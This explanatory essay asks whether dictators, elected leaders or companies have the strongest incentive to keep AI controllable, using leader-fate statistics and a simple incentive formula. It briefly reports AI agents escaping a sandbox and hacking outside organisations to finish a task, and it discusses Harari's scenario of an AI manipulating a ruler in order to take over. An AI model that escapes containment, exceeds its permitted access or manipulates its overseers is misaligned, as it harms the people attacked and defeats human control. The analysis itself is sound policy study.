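# Whether autocrats have stronger incentives than democracies or companies to keep AI controllable

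## The claim and what it depends on

Controllability is the degree to which people with authority over an AI system can direct, correct, limit and stop it. A developer that wants more of it puts money and staff into testing and oversight, releases its systems later, and sometimes settles for weaker ones, sacrifices known together as the safety tax. An autocrat (a ruler whom no free election can remove), an elected government or a company's management decides how large a safety tax to accept, and they would not all lose the same amount if control failed. Some writers think autocrats have the strongest reason to accept a large one.

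The strongest version of the argument is that a dictator should spend more than an elected leader or a company would to keep the same AI system under control, given the same danger. Control is lost when the system acts against the will of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. An elected leader may then lose an office that she would have left within a few years anyway, and a company's owners may lose their investment. A dictator may lose his power, and with it his freedom or his life. He also expects to stay in power, so he will probably still be there if the harm arrives in ten years, and he can order the spending without persuading a parliament or a board.

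### Who has argued it

Max Tegmark has made the case about China most plainly. He is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that called in 2023 for a pause in advanced AI development. In a CNBC interview that appears in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), he said that the Chinese government would have reason not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can outsmart humans, even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control". He reasons that developers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a party that wants above all to stay in power will not let its companies build something that could displace it, even without a treaty.

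Elon Musk says he made this argument to Chinese leaders in person. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* describes a July 2023 online discussion in which he recalled telling senior officials on a recent trip that a "digital superintelligence" could supplant the Communist Party, and said the idea seemed to resonate. Butts, in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*, dates the trip to May of that year. Tegmark, who has the story from Musk, says that the officials reacted strongly, that some had never thought of it, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. But he places the meeting in "early 2023", and China's foreign ministry gave CNBC no immediate comment on it. If rules did appear within a month of the meeting, officials had very likely been drafting them before it. The anecdote is decent evidence that Chinese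 leaders have heard the argument, but it does little to show that the argument influenced them.

Musk and Tegmark apply their reasoning to Washington as well as Beijing, without comparing the strength of their incentives. Musk said that "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," and Tegmark expects both governments to impose safety standards on their own companies to protect themselves. Craig Addison did make a comparison in an older South China Morning Post opinion piece, *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, written when most experts thought superintelligence was decades away. He described a "god-slave" scenario, in which the first developer of a superintelligence keeps it locked up for fear of losing control, and judged a totalitarian government likelier to do this than "a Google". He offered little support beyond the fact that Chinese censors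 ban supernatural stories because these suggest forces that the Party cannot control. It is fairly easy to argue that Beijing has a strong reason to want controllable AI, but showing that its reason is stronger than an elected government's or a company's also requires premises about elected governments and companies, which the claim's proponents have mostly left out.

The opposite view is that dictators are too misinformed and overconfident to respond to the danger. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) recalls that "authoritarian crisis bungling" made the Chernobyl nuclear accident worse, and *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI itself distorts dictators' decisions. On this view, dictators also want obedient tools more than safe ones. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, raised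 a similar worry when he replied to Musk that Xi Jinping would use AI to cement "totalitarian control".

### Control of what, and by whom

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and found that even extensive discussions of losing control rarely establish what control is. Most describe the loss as a failure to constrain or oversee an AI system. The paper defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as always relative to who holds it and at what level. Controllability, as defined above, is narrower because it concerns the machine, but it still matters who holds the control. The "people with authority" may be a safety team, a minister or one man, and a system that obeys one man perfectly can leave everyone else with less control over their lives than before.

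In arguments about China the word has at least three meanings, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

Controllability is the ability of human operators to redirect an AI system, restrict it or switch it off. Xi spoke of control in this sense in July 2026, when he said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

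Political control concerns what the system says and does among the public. Chinese chatbots will not answer questions on topics that the Party considers sensitive. Addison recalls one that disappeared from a Chinese platform after it gave "To live in America" as its answer to a question about the Chinese dream. Its operators had not lost human control of it, since they could and did take it down. A regime can also censor a chatbot without being any better able to contain the underlying model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, works under Chinese censorship, yet The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 its model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

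National control of AI means that a country can build and run it without depending on foreigners. China is pursuing this by trying to create its own chip industry in response to American export restrictions. Part of a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, also concerns national control, warning that American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* reads the essay as centred on political security rather than on AI that escapes its operators, and Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, points out that the essay does not mention human extinction. The minister's alarm therefore does not support Tegmark's claim, which uses "control" in a different sense.

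The distinction also helps in assessing the best short objection to Tegmark. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule, because people made similar predictions about the internet and "they all proved to be false". She expects Beijing to try to dominate AGI while limiting what AGI may do at home. Her forecast is persuasive about political control, since the Party did adopt the internet and censor it. It is less persuasive about human control, because censorship works on people, who can fear punishment, and nobody yet knows whether a ruler could have a comparable hold over a system that outsmarts him.

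### What kind of loss

Whether autocrats have the stronger incentive depends partly on what losing control of AI would lead to. One possibility is a global catastrophe that spares no one. Tegmark's essay *The Hopium Wars* argues that in an AGI race between the United States and China "the only winners will be machines", and in July 2026 he said in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose and take the rest of the world along. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in Shanghai that all countries want to prevent an AI takeover and that any country that found a good method would gladly share it (Yicai Global, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). If everyone dies, the general secretary, the president and the chief executive all lose their lives. The autocrat's loss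 of power adds little to that, so a difference in incentive would have to come from something else, such as what each leader believes or what he would have to give up to prevent the catastrophe. Their incentives would differ more if a takeover left people alive under machine rule, because a sitting ruler would lose power and a retired president would lose nothing comparable. Musk's warning to the Chinese officials fits this milder case better than it fits extinction.

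A loss of control can also affect only one regime. Someone might sabotage or capture the AI systems that a ruler's police and army depend on, or an AI adviser might come to steer the ruler, a danger that the historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks is greater in dictatorships. The AI need not seize power itself; Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control through disruption alone. The claim is most plausible in these cases, because the ruler could lose everything while foreign governments and most companies lost almost nothing, and he has nobody else to rely on for prevention.

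For lesser accidents, the claim may be backwards, because a company may be more exposed to them than a dictator. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that experimental agents, AI systems that take their own actions to pursue a task, had broken out of a test and into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Tegmark, the system spent four and a half days on its task, found that the best way to finish it was to hack its way onto the open internet, and then got into four outside organisations. He called the episode a "canary in the coal mine" but agreed that it had done no enormous harm. The harm fell on the companies that the agents attacked and on OpenAI, whose chief executive was meeting lawmakers in Washington within days. An accident of this size would hardly affect a ruler. Even Chernobyl, which left an exclusion zone twice the size of London, did its direct damage to the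 people who worked and lived nearby.

### Rulers, elected governments and companies

CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports statements that all three kinds of decision-maker made within a few days of one another in September 2026. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed regulations into law the United States would "lose the race to China". The Chinese government, whose leader had himself warned of a loss of control in June, rejected a slowdown too. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS that Beijing saw the idea as an American bid for technological dominance. Judging by these statements alone, the companies look the most cautious, which is not what one would expect from the claim. But a call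 for everybody to slow down commits the caller to little, and public statements are not enough to establish what each would give up to keep AI controllable.

"Ruler" is also too broad a category, because personalist and party autocrats face different incentives. A personalist autocrat decides largely alone. He chooses how much to spend on controlling AI, and he falls if that control fails. No colleague can overrule him while he is in power. A party autocrat rules through an organised party that can outlive him. He may lose his post while the party keeps its monopoly on power, so part of the harm falls on the party instead of on him. The party will also include younger members who expect to govern in thirty years and have reason to care about dangers that the present leader will not live to see.

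Most of the argument is about China, and Musk warned that the Party, not Xi specifically, would be displaced. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* notes that the Chinese constitution rules out any political challenge to the Party's monopoly on power. That provision protects the Party but does not guarantee any individual's post. Findings about lone dictators therefore apply to China only to the extent that Xi resembles one, and China's actions are weak evidence about lone dictators.

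### A rule for comparing incentives

None of these writers sets the claim out as a calculation. A crude one is useful all the same, because it keeps apart several quantities that the debate tends to run together. The rule below is a simplification made for the purpose of this comparison, and no one cited above has proposed it. A decision-maker has reason to pay for control when

b × Δp × L × h > c

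where

- Δp is the real cut in the chance of a loss of control that the spending would bring about;
- b is the fraction of that cut in which the decision-maker believes;
- L is the harm that would fall on the decision-maker, which is his exposure;
- h is the chance that he still holds the stake when the harm comes;
- c is the cost, including any capability or speed given up, in the same units as L.

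Suppose a programme costs 10 and cuts the chance of a loss of control from 5% to 3% (Δp = 0.02), and the full loss would be 1,000. Suppose also that the decision-maker believes the programme will achieve the full cut, would bear the whole loss and is certain to still be there when it comes, so b and h are both 1. His expected gain is 1 × 0.02 × 1,000 × 1 = 20, which is more than the programme costs, so he should pay for it.

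His gain is twice what he gives up. If he believed in only half of the cut, or would bear only half of the loss, or had an even chance of being gone by then, the gain would fall to 10 and would no longer exceed what he gives up. Smaller shortfalls multiply together, so if b and h are both 0.7, neither of which sounds reckless, the gain is 9.8.

The claim's proponents argue that L and, less openly, h are large for a dictator. The critics who call dictators misinformed are talking about b. Both can be right. A ruler who has ten times an elected leader's exposure but believes in a tenth as much of the danger has exactly the same reason to spend money on reducing it. The critics who say that dictators want obedience object that the ruler would be spending on something else, whose Δp for other people might be zero or negative.

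Competition with foreign rivals mainly affects c. Addison described this effect in the same article where he called totalitarian governments more likely to lock up a superintelligence. He argued that a locked-up system would do less than a free one, so China would lose the race to the runner-up if it locked up its own. He concluded that Beijing must compete to win, even at the risk of releasing something it cannot control.

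If Tegmark is right that nobody yet knows how to control AGI, then spending on control yields little or no Δp, however much the ruler has to lose. The only reliable way to cut the risk would then be not to build AGI, which means giving up everything the technology would have brought. Tegmark thinks that sacrifice is worthwhile, which is why he speaks of China declining to build AGI at all. But one country's restraint removes only part of a global danger, because somebody else may build AGI. Tegmark acknowledges this when he imagines the American and Chinese governments, having restrained their own companies, asking how to keep North Korea from building it.

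Even where the inequality holds, the incentive it describes does not guarantee that AI stays controllable. A ruler can see the danger and approve the money, and still end up with a system that nobody can stop, because the people who build it spent the money on something else or because the methods did not work. He can also change his mind about how much to give up for control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into periods, two of which are a fair test of how steady an autocracy's demand for control is. Between 2020 and late 2022 the Party reasserted its control over technology companies; from then until early 2025 it loosened the restrictions to revive economic growth. These measures concerned companies more than the behaviour of AI systems, so the parallel is loose. But the Party presumably wanted to stay in power just as much in 2023 as in 2021, so the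 change is better explained by control doing more harm to growth than by the Party having less to lose.

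## What a ruler personally stands to lose

The argument that autocrats will be careful with AI assumes that losing power is far worse for them than for elected leaders. Political scientists have collected records of what happened to leaders after they left office, and these support the assumption well. It is much less clear that a leader with more to lose will take fewer risks.

### How leaders fare after losing office

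*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), by Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans, compares what happened to democratic and nondemocratic leaders from 1919 to 2004. In the year after leaving office, 41% of nondemocratic leaders suffered exile, imprisonment or death, compared with 7% of democratic leaders.

Some autocrats run a much higher risk than others. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) cites work by Abel Escribà-Folch, who found that the punishment falls disproportionately on personalist and military rulers. A ruler who heads an organised party has colleagues with an interest in an orderly succession. Xi Jinping's two predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, both retired safely. The average for all autocrats therefore probably overstates the risk to a Chinese leader, although Xi has gathered more personal power than either predecessor and may have made more enemies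 in doing so.

How a leader loses power affects his fate even more than the kind of regime he led. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, examined 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. He called an exit regular if it followed the country's rules or conventions, as retirements and election defeats do. Irregular exits broke them, nearly always through force or the threat of it, as in coups, revolts, civil war defeats and assassinations. He counted 1,319 regular exits and roughly 500 irregular ones, including 43 that foreign states caused. For each leader, he recorded the severest punishment within a year of leaving office, so that it would reflect the leader's conduct in office rather than anything he did afterwards.

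About 8% of the leaders who left office in a regular way suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly. Of the irregular group, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died (figures are rounded). Part of the gap between the two groups follows from the definitions, because an assassinated leader counts as both irregularly removed and dead. But exile and prison account for most of it. Goemans points out that someone who has just taken power by force has good reason to exile or imprison his predecessor, who could otherwise rally supporters and take it back.

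These two sets of figures may describe much the same thing. Suppose that, under any regime, 8% of leaders suffer after a regular exit and 80% after an irregular one. A group in which 41% suffer overall must then have irregular exits about 46% of the time, and a group in which 7% suffer must have almost none. This estimate is rough because the true rates may differ between regimes. But it suggests that autocrats suffer more mainly because they are removed by force more often, and that an elected leader removed by force would fare badly too.

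If an AI system seized power from an elected president, it would remove her outside the rules. The 7% figure comes mostly from lost elections and retirements, so it would be a poor guide to what happened to her next. In an outright takeover, the president's and the dictator's personal risks are therefore more similar than the headline comparison suggests. Their risks differ most after a disaster that leaves human politics running, when she has to answer to voters and he has to worry about his generals.

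Lost wars are probably the closest historical parallel to an AI disaster that everyone could see. Goemans estimated the risks of regular and irregular exit separately, and found that defeat in a war or an international crisis raised only the risk of an irregular one. He explains this partly by arguing that defeat persuades many people at once that their leader is incompetent, and lets each potential plotter feel confident that others will join him. An AI disaster might have the same effect. The parallel is imperfect, because officers who have lost a war may also seize power to rescue their careers, stop a reform of the army or overturn a peace treaty, and an AI accident would not usually give them such motives.

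### Buying a safe exit

In 2011 Libya's neighbours and Western powers urged Muammar Gaddafi to step down and accept asylum. He refused, and Libyan rebels killed him later that year. Albertus and Menaldo argue that refusals like his are not irrational, because an opposition has good reason to promise a dictator safety while he still commands an army but little reason to keep the promise once he no longer does. Politicians who were not party to the deal may later come to power and care about it even less.

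Some dictators have protected themselves from punishment after a transition to democracy by writing the new democracy's constitution beforehand. Albertus and Menaldo looked at the last ruler before each of 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004, and found that 19 of them (17%) suffered exile, prison or death. In 54 of these cases, the new democracy started with a constitution written by the dictatorship. Five of those 54 rulers (9%) were punished, none by death, compared with 14 of the other 59 (24%). Augusto Pinochet's constitution in Chile, for example, let members of the old regime sit as senators for life, tilted the electoral system in their favour and allowed the military to choose its own head. Later governments often leave such rules in place because changing them takes a broad coalition, and because an attack on them would give the army and the old elite a clear signal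 to act together.

Dictators strong enough to impose a constitution might be hard to punish anyway, which may explain part of the difference between 9% and 24%. Albertus and Menaldo try to correct for this statistically by using only the variation in constitutions that they can trace to the strength of the state and of the legislature before the transition. This helps only if a strong state and legislature don't protect former rulers in other ways, and they might. The sample also leaves out dictators who lost power to other dictators and counts the Victorian prime minister William Gladstone as an outgoing autocrat, so its 17% figure is a poor guide to the risk dictators face in general.

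A ruler can spend money on making his ouster less likely, or he can arrange things so that an ouster would hurt him less. The second approach seems to work fairly well against human rivals. It is hard to see how it could work against an AI system that nobody can stop, because a constitution protects a former ruler only as long as soldiers, judges and politicians can enforce it. A dictator who had secured a comfortable retirement from human politics would still be fully exposed to a loss of control over AI.

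Humans carried out every ouster in these records, so the 80% figure reflects the motives of human successors, who fear a comeback and often want revenge. An AI system that had taken over a country might leave a powerless old ruler alone, or it might get rid of anyone who could rally people to switch it off. We cannot tell which from the history of coups. The records are better evidence of what rulers fear. A dictator who hears that AI might cost him his position will probably think of how Gaddafi was killed, while a prime minister will probably expect to retire safely, as her predecessors did.

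### More to lose, and several ways to lose it

A ruler can fall to a coup, a revolt or a foreign army as well as to an AI system, and his life is at stake in each case. Measures that lower one of these risks can raise another. For example, a control programme that delays an AI system his army or police were counting on makes a loss of control less likely, but it may also leave him weaker against a foreign rival or his own officers.

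The programme from the earlier example costs 10 and cuts the chance of a loss of control from 5% to 3%. Suppose it also raises the ruler's chance of falling to a rival or a coup by 2.5 percentage points, and that such a fall would be as bad for him as a loss of control. His total risk of losing power then rises by half a point. The table shows the programme's net gain, after its cost, for three levels of exposure, assuming the decision-maker believes the figures and will certainly still be there when the harm comes.

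| Exposure | Net gain if the programme only lowers the AI risk | Net gain if it also raises the risk of a coup or defeat by 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | −10.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | −15 |
| 10,000 | 190 | −60 |

In the middle column, the programme goes from a bad investment to an excellent one as the ruler's exposure rises, which is what the claim's proponents expect. In the right-hand column, it starts as a bad investment and gets worse, so the most exposed ruler has the strongest reason to refuse it, even if he is well informed and sensible.

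The result depends on how much the ruler would lose in a coup compared with an AI takeover. If he would lose less than 80% as much in a coup, perhaps because he has a home and money abroad, then greater exposure again gives him more reason to support the programme. So a ruler who has arranged a safe exile might be the one most willing to pay for controllable AI.

Debs and Goemans use similar reasoning in their model of war. Two governments in a dispute can usually both do better by settling than by fighting, because war is destructive. But a leader who makes concessions to reach a settlement may lose office for it. This risk matters little to a leader who would simply retire, but one who would face prison or death will hold out for better terms, which makes war more likely because the other side may not be willing to offer them. The model predicts that leaders will concede less the harsher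 their punishment would be and the more their hold on office depends on the outcome. Debs and Goemans offer this as an explanation of why democracies so seldom fight each other. An autocrat who gives up military AI capability to keep his systems controllable is making a similar concession, and the model gives no reason to think that fear of punishment would make him more willing to do so.

A leader who already expects to fall has a further reason to take risks, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection. Once he expects prison or death, a worse disaster can add little to his punishment, while an unlikely success might save him. Goemans applied this reasoning to the First World War in a 2000 book. By his account, German and Russian leaders kept fighting a war they realised they were losing because of what they expected to happen to them after they lost office, not because of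 the chance of losing it. Both monarchs lost power. Wilhelm II fled to the Netherlands, and the Bolsheviks shot Nicholas II.

Idi Amin of Uganda is a cruder example of a ruler who had a great deal to lose but did not become cautious. By 1978 his economy was collapsing and he had begun to purge his inner circle, which led some of his best regiments to revolt. He put the revolt down, and when the survivors fled into Tanzania he sent his army after them. Goemans reports that people at the time saw the invasion mainly as a way to deal with the threat from his own soldiers. Tanzania drove him from power the following year.

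A ruler who is likely to be overthrown could have good reason to use a risky AI system. Suppose he has a 60% chance of falling to a coup this year, and his security service offers him a poorly tested AI system to watch the officer corps. It would halve the risk of a coup to 30%, but add a 20% chance of a loss of control that would also remove him from power. If the two risks are independent, his overall chance of losing power drops from 60% to 44%, so he should use the system. For a secure ruler with only a 4% risk of a coup, the system would halve that risk too, but raise his overall chance of losing power from 4% to about 22%. The comparison doesn't depend on how much either man values his life, as long as both kinds of fall would be equally bad for him.

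This objection has limits, because many control measures need not weaken a ruler. An off switch, a record of who gave which order and strict rules about who may use a system sacrifice little speed, and they would also make it harder for a disloyal general to turn the system against the ruler. Evidence from wars also applies only loosely here. Goemans found that leaders who start conflicts face a lower risk of removal, especially irregular removal, but he notes that leaders choose which conflicts to start, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit of starting one.

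Even so, the objection seriously weakens the claim, because it applies to the rulers for whom the data on exposure seem to support the claim most. Personalist and military rulers suffer the worst fates after losing office, but a ruler who expects to be removed by force is also the most likely to gamble. A ruler who is secure in office but would suffer terribly if he lost it has the best reason to be careful. Xi may well be such a ruler, but many dictators are not.

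### When everyone loses

The figures above cover leaders who lose office while the rest of society carries on. In a catastrophe that no one escapes, an autocrat faces no greater personal risk than anyone else.

How far this weakens the claim depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose both leaders count their own death as a loss of 1,000, and a takeover that leaves people alive as a loss of 800 for the autocrat and 100 for the elected leader. If every loss of control were of this milder kind, his expected loss would be eight times hers. If half of them would kill everyone, his expected loss would be 900 and hers 550, or about 1.6 times as much. If nine in ten would, the figures would be 980 and 910, a difference of about 8%. The figure of 100 may also be too low, because it treats a takeover as something like early retirement for the elected leader, when the machine would be removing her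 by force. If she counted the milder takeover as a loss of 600, the autocrat's expected loss would be only a third higher than hers even with no risk of extinction.

Any leader who believed that an AI system had a serious chance of killing everyone, himself included, would have an excellent selfish reason to prevent it, almost regardless of how he came to power. The claim that autocrats have a stronger incentive than elected leaders is therefore weakest for the disasters that people like Max Tegmark worry about most. If a race to superintelligence would end in extinction, Tegmark's argument that Beijing will hold back applies about equally well to Washington, so it doesn't support the idea that dictators will be more careful.

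### Capturing one man

In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictatorships are an easier target for an AI than democracies. He says the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates, who could overthrow a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier or turn him into a puppet. A ruler who gives an AI system a great deal of power puts it in the same position. In the United States, an AI that had learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaigning organisations. In a dictatorship, it would only have to manipulate "a single paranoid individual".

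Harari envisions a quiet takeover in which the ruler stays in his palace and signs the orders, but an AI system decides what they say. In a conversation transcribed by archive.tw, he calls this far more likely than the robot rebellions of science fiction.

Harari probably exaggerates how easily an AI could gain power by capturing a dictator. Capturing a ruler is useful only as long as other people obey him. If his orders threatened his generals, they could overthrow him, as subordinates have overthrown many autocrats. In a party autocracy, the AI would have to manipulate a whole leadership with its own sources of information. Democracies may also be less protected than the list of American institutions suggests. If congressional offices, courts, newsrooms and companies all relied on the same two or three AI models, a fault in one model could affect many centres of power at once. Still, a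 legislature or a court can lawfully refuse to go along with a manipulated president, while under a dictator the only effective refusal may be a coup. Harari seems right that the danger is greater where one man decides, and greatest under a personalist ruler.

Under the rule for comparing incentives, a ruler's reason to spend money on preventing a loss of control depends on how far the spending would reduce the chance of it. A high chance is not always easy to reduce, so a greater danger does not always create a stronger incentive. Suppose that the chance of an AI capturing the government is 10% in a dictatorship and 2% in a democracy. If a testing programme would halve either figure, it would cut the dictator's risk by five percentage points and the elected leader's by one. The dictator would then have five times as much reason to pay for it, even before counting his greater exposure, and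 Harari's argument would considerably strengthen the claim.

But testing may not halve both. Engineers can look for signs that a system deceives or flatters its users, and that would help in either country. They can do little about the weakness Harari identifies, that nobody can overrule the ruler once he has come under the system's influence. To fix that, he would have to give independent access to information, and the power to countermand his orders, to the subordinates he already has most reason to fear. He would accept a higher risk of a coup in exchange for a lower risk of capture, and in the coup example that exchange became less attractive as his exposure grew. An elected leader does not face this choice, because her country's constitution already gives other people the power to stop her.

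A ruler has an easier defence, which is to refuse to trust AI. Harari tells Spotmedia that no dictator wants to bring into being a force that is stronger than he is and that he cannot keep in check. In the conversation on archive.tw, he says that the only thing still missing for a takeover is enough trust in the algorithm among the people higher up. If dictators are as suspicious as their reputation suggests, they may keep AI away from the most important decisions, and this would be a case of personal risk making rulers cautious.

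Dictators' suspicion could also lead them to rely more on AI. Harari argues that Soviet-style governments worked badly partly because officials at the centre could not analyse all the information that reached them, and that AI might do this much better. Replacing officials with AI also leaves fewer people who might plot against the ruler. A dictator who fears his ministers more than his computers therefore has a strong reason to hand their work to AI, and Roman and Soviet history would encourage that fear.

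## How far ahead rulers, elected leaders and companies look

Even decision-makers with a lot to lose have little reason to prevent a harm that will come after they are gone. Some dictators look further ahead than presidents or chief executives, as one might expect of rulers with no fixed term, but many lose power within a few years.

### Settled rulers and raiders

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) begins with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best government because the king owns the country and, like a house owner, fixes the wiring when it is wrong. Olson thinks the villager was partly right. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so his victims have no reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and taxes the same people every year collects more when they are richer, so he benefits from keeping other thieves away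 and providing public goods. On this reasoning, a ruler who expects to tax a country for decades should also want to stop an AI system from wrecking it.

But Olson adds that this holds only while the ruler expects to stay. A ruler worried about lasting the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, repudiating his debts and printing money. If he has no reason to care about the future, he has the incentives of a roving bandit. Olson thinks many autocrats have been in this position at least some of the time, and cites the long record of confiscations and debased coinages.

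Olson argues that even a secure ruler spends too little on protection and other public goods. If the ruler collects a third of any rise in national income, he stops spending once the last dollar raises that income by only three dollars, because he receives just one of them. A voting majority has a larger stake in what the country gains or loses, because it earns income in the economy as well as collecting taxes. However, Olson suspects that democratic leaders' time horizons are "perhaps even shorter" than a typical autocrat's.

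The theory needs some adjustment for AI. A ruler who improves his country's irrigation collects more tax at every harvest, so he recovers some of the cost even if his reign is fairly short. But spending to prevent a single disaster, such as losing control of AI, brings him no benefit if he loses power before the disaster would have happened.

### How long leaders last

Autocrats vary widely in how long they keep power. Gaddafi ruled Libya for 42 years, Pinochet ruled Chile for more than 16 and Amin ruled Uganda for eight. Paul-Henri Damiba took over Burkina Faso in a coup in January 2022 and lost it in another that September. In China, Jiang Zemin led the Communist Party for 13 years and Hu Jintao for ten, while Xi Jinping has led it since 2012. The longest-serving elected leaders don't stay in office as long as the longest-ruling autocrats. An American president can win only two four-year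 terms, and six people served as British prime minister between 2016 and 2024, although Angela Merkel governed Germany for 16 years.

Elected leaders who try to entrench themselves don't usually last as long as Gaddafi or Pinochet. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) identified 27 cases since 1999 in which a president or prime minister eroded a democracy. These leaders spent an average of nine years in office, about as long as a two-term American president. Twenty left office without completing a transition to authoritarian rule, most often because they lost an election or reached a term limit. Only the presidents of Nicaragua and Venezuela turned their countries into consolidated autocracies.

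A leader who runs the same risk of losing office every year stays in power for an average of 20 years if that risk is 5%, about nine years if it is 11% and a little under seven if it is 15%. The control programme from the earlier example costs 10 and is worth 20 to someone who is certain to hold his stake when the harm comes. The table shows what the programme is worth to three leaders with the same exposure, and how far off the harm can be before the programme is worth less than it costs.

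| Leader | Value if the harm is due in two years | Value if it is due in ten years | Programme worth its cost if the harm is due within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler with a 5% yearly risk of losing office | 18 | 12 | 13.5 years |
| Ruler with a 15% yearly risk | 14 | 4 | 4.3 years |
| Elected leader sure to serve eight years, then leave | 20 | 0 | 8 years |

Of the three, only the secure ruler has reason to prevent a harm due in ten years. He has a 0.60 chance of still ruling by then, compared with 0.20 for the insecure ruler. All three have reason to prevent a harm due in two years, and the elected leader benefits most because she is certain to still be in office. She also has a stronger incentive than the insecure ruler to prevent any harm due within eight years. These comparisons slightly overstate her incentive, since real presidents can lose their second election and are on average halfway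 through their time in office.

Having more to lose can make up for a short horizon. The insecure ruler would find it worthwhile to prevent the ten-year harm if he stood to lose about two and a half times as much as the table assumes, and personalist and military rulers may well have that much at stake. But the threat of violent removal that gives them more to lose also shortens their horizon, so multiplying their stakes by the length of a secure reign exaggerates their incentive.

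The zero for the elected leader includes only what she would lose as an office-holder. A catastrophe that spares no one would harm any decision-maker still alive, in office or not, and a retired politician in her fifties is more likely to be alive in ten years than a dictator in his seventies.

### When the harm might come

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people at nearly everything range from a few years to several decades. Some people expect disaster within a few years. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, then 58, writes about his chances of reaching 65 without first being killed in an AI apocalypse.

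Anyone who thinks this likely can't give much weight to a dictator's long tenure, because nearly all the leaders in office today could still be there when the harm comes. Long tenure also matters little if the harm is far off. If it is 25 years away, the programme is worth only 5.5 to the ruler with a 5% yearly risk, and he should refuse to pay for it. If he and the elected leader are equally exposed, his longer horizon leads him to a different decision only if the harm comes between eight and about 13.5 years from now. Tripling his exposure would extend the upper end to about 35 years, but few rulers live that long after taking power.

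A leader who is unsure when the harm will come would have to average over the possible dates. If it is equally likely to come in two years or in ten, the programme is worth 15 to the secure ruler, 10 to the elected leader and about 9 to the insecure ruler. The secure ruler's advantage is much smaller than when everyone is certain that the harm is ten years away.

### Voters who reward relief

An elected leader might neglect prevention even if she expected to be in office for the disaster, because voters may not reward her for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data from the 3,141 US counties on presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they compared total federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness in the three years before an election with the change in the vote for the president's party. They controlled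 for fixed differences between counties and for national swings.

Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, and the party gained about one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

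Healy and Malhotra concluded that shortsightedness probably isn't the explanation, despite the reference to myopia in their paper's title, because the results barely changed when they counted only spending in the year before the election. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term. The paper found more support for the idea that voters like to receive money directly, since relief won votes when it was paid to individuals but not when it was spent on collective purposes such as clearing debris.

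If they are right, longer terms would do little to improve presidents' incentives. Keeping AI controllable is a collective good, not a payment to individual voters, so a president might get no credit for it however long she stayed in office. Elections would then reduce her stake in prevention as well as shorten the time she has that stake.

Other researchers are more optimistic about voters. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who found that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information or have misconceptions about its advantages over relief. A lack of personal experience with disasters didn't explain their opposition. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who think legislators underestimate public interest in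 preparedness and could win votes by supporting it. These findings concern what voters want, while Healy and Malhotra studied how they voted, so both could be correct. Voters may approve of prevention when asked about it but give it no weight on election day.

### Executives and the next quarter

Company managers may have to answer for their results every three months. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives at 401 firms and interviewed 20 more. They asked what a company would do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to narrowly miss its earnings target. Among those at listed companies, 79.9% said it would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% said it would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Overall, 78% would give up some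 economic value to keep earnings smooth.

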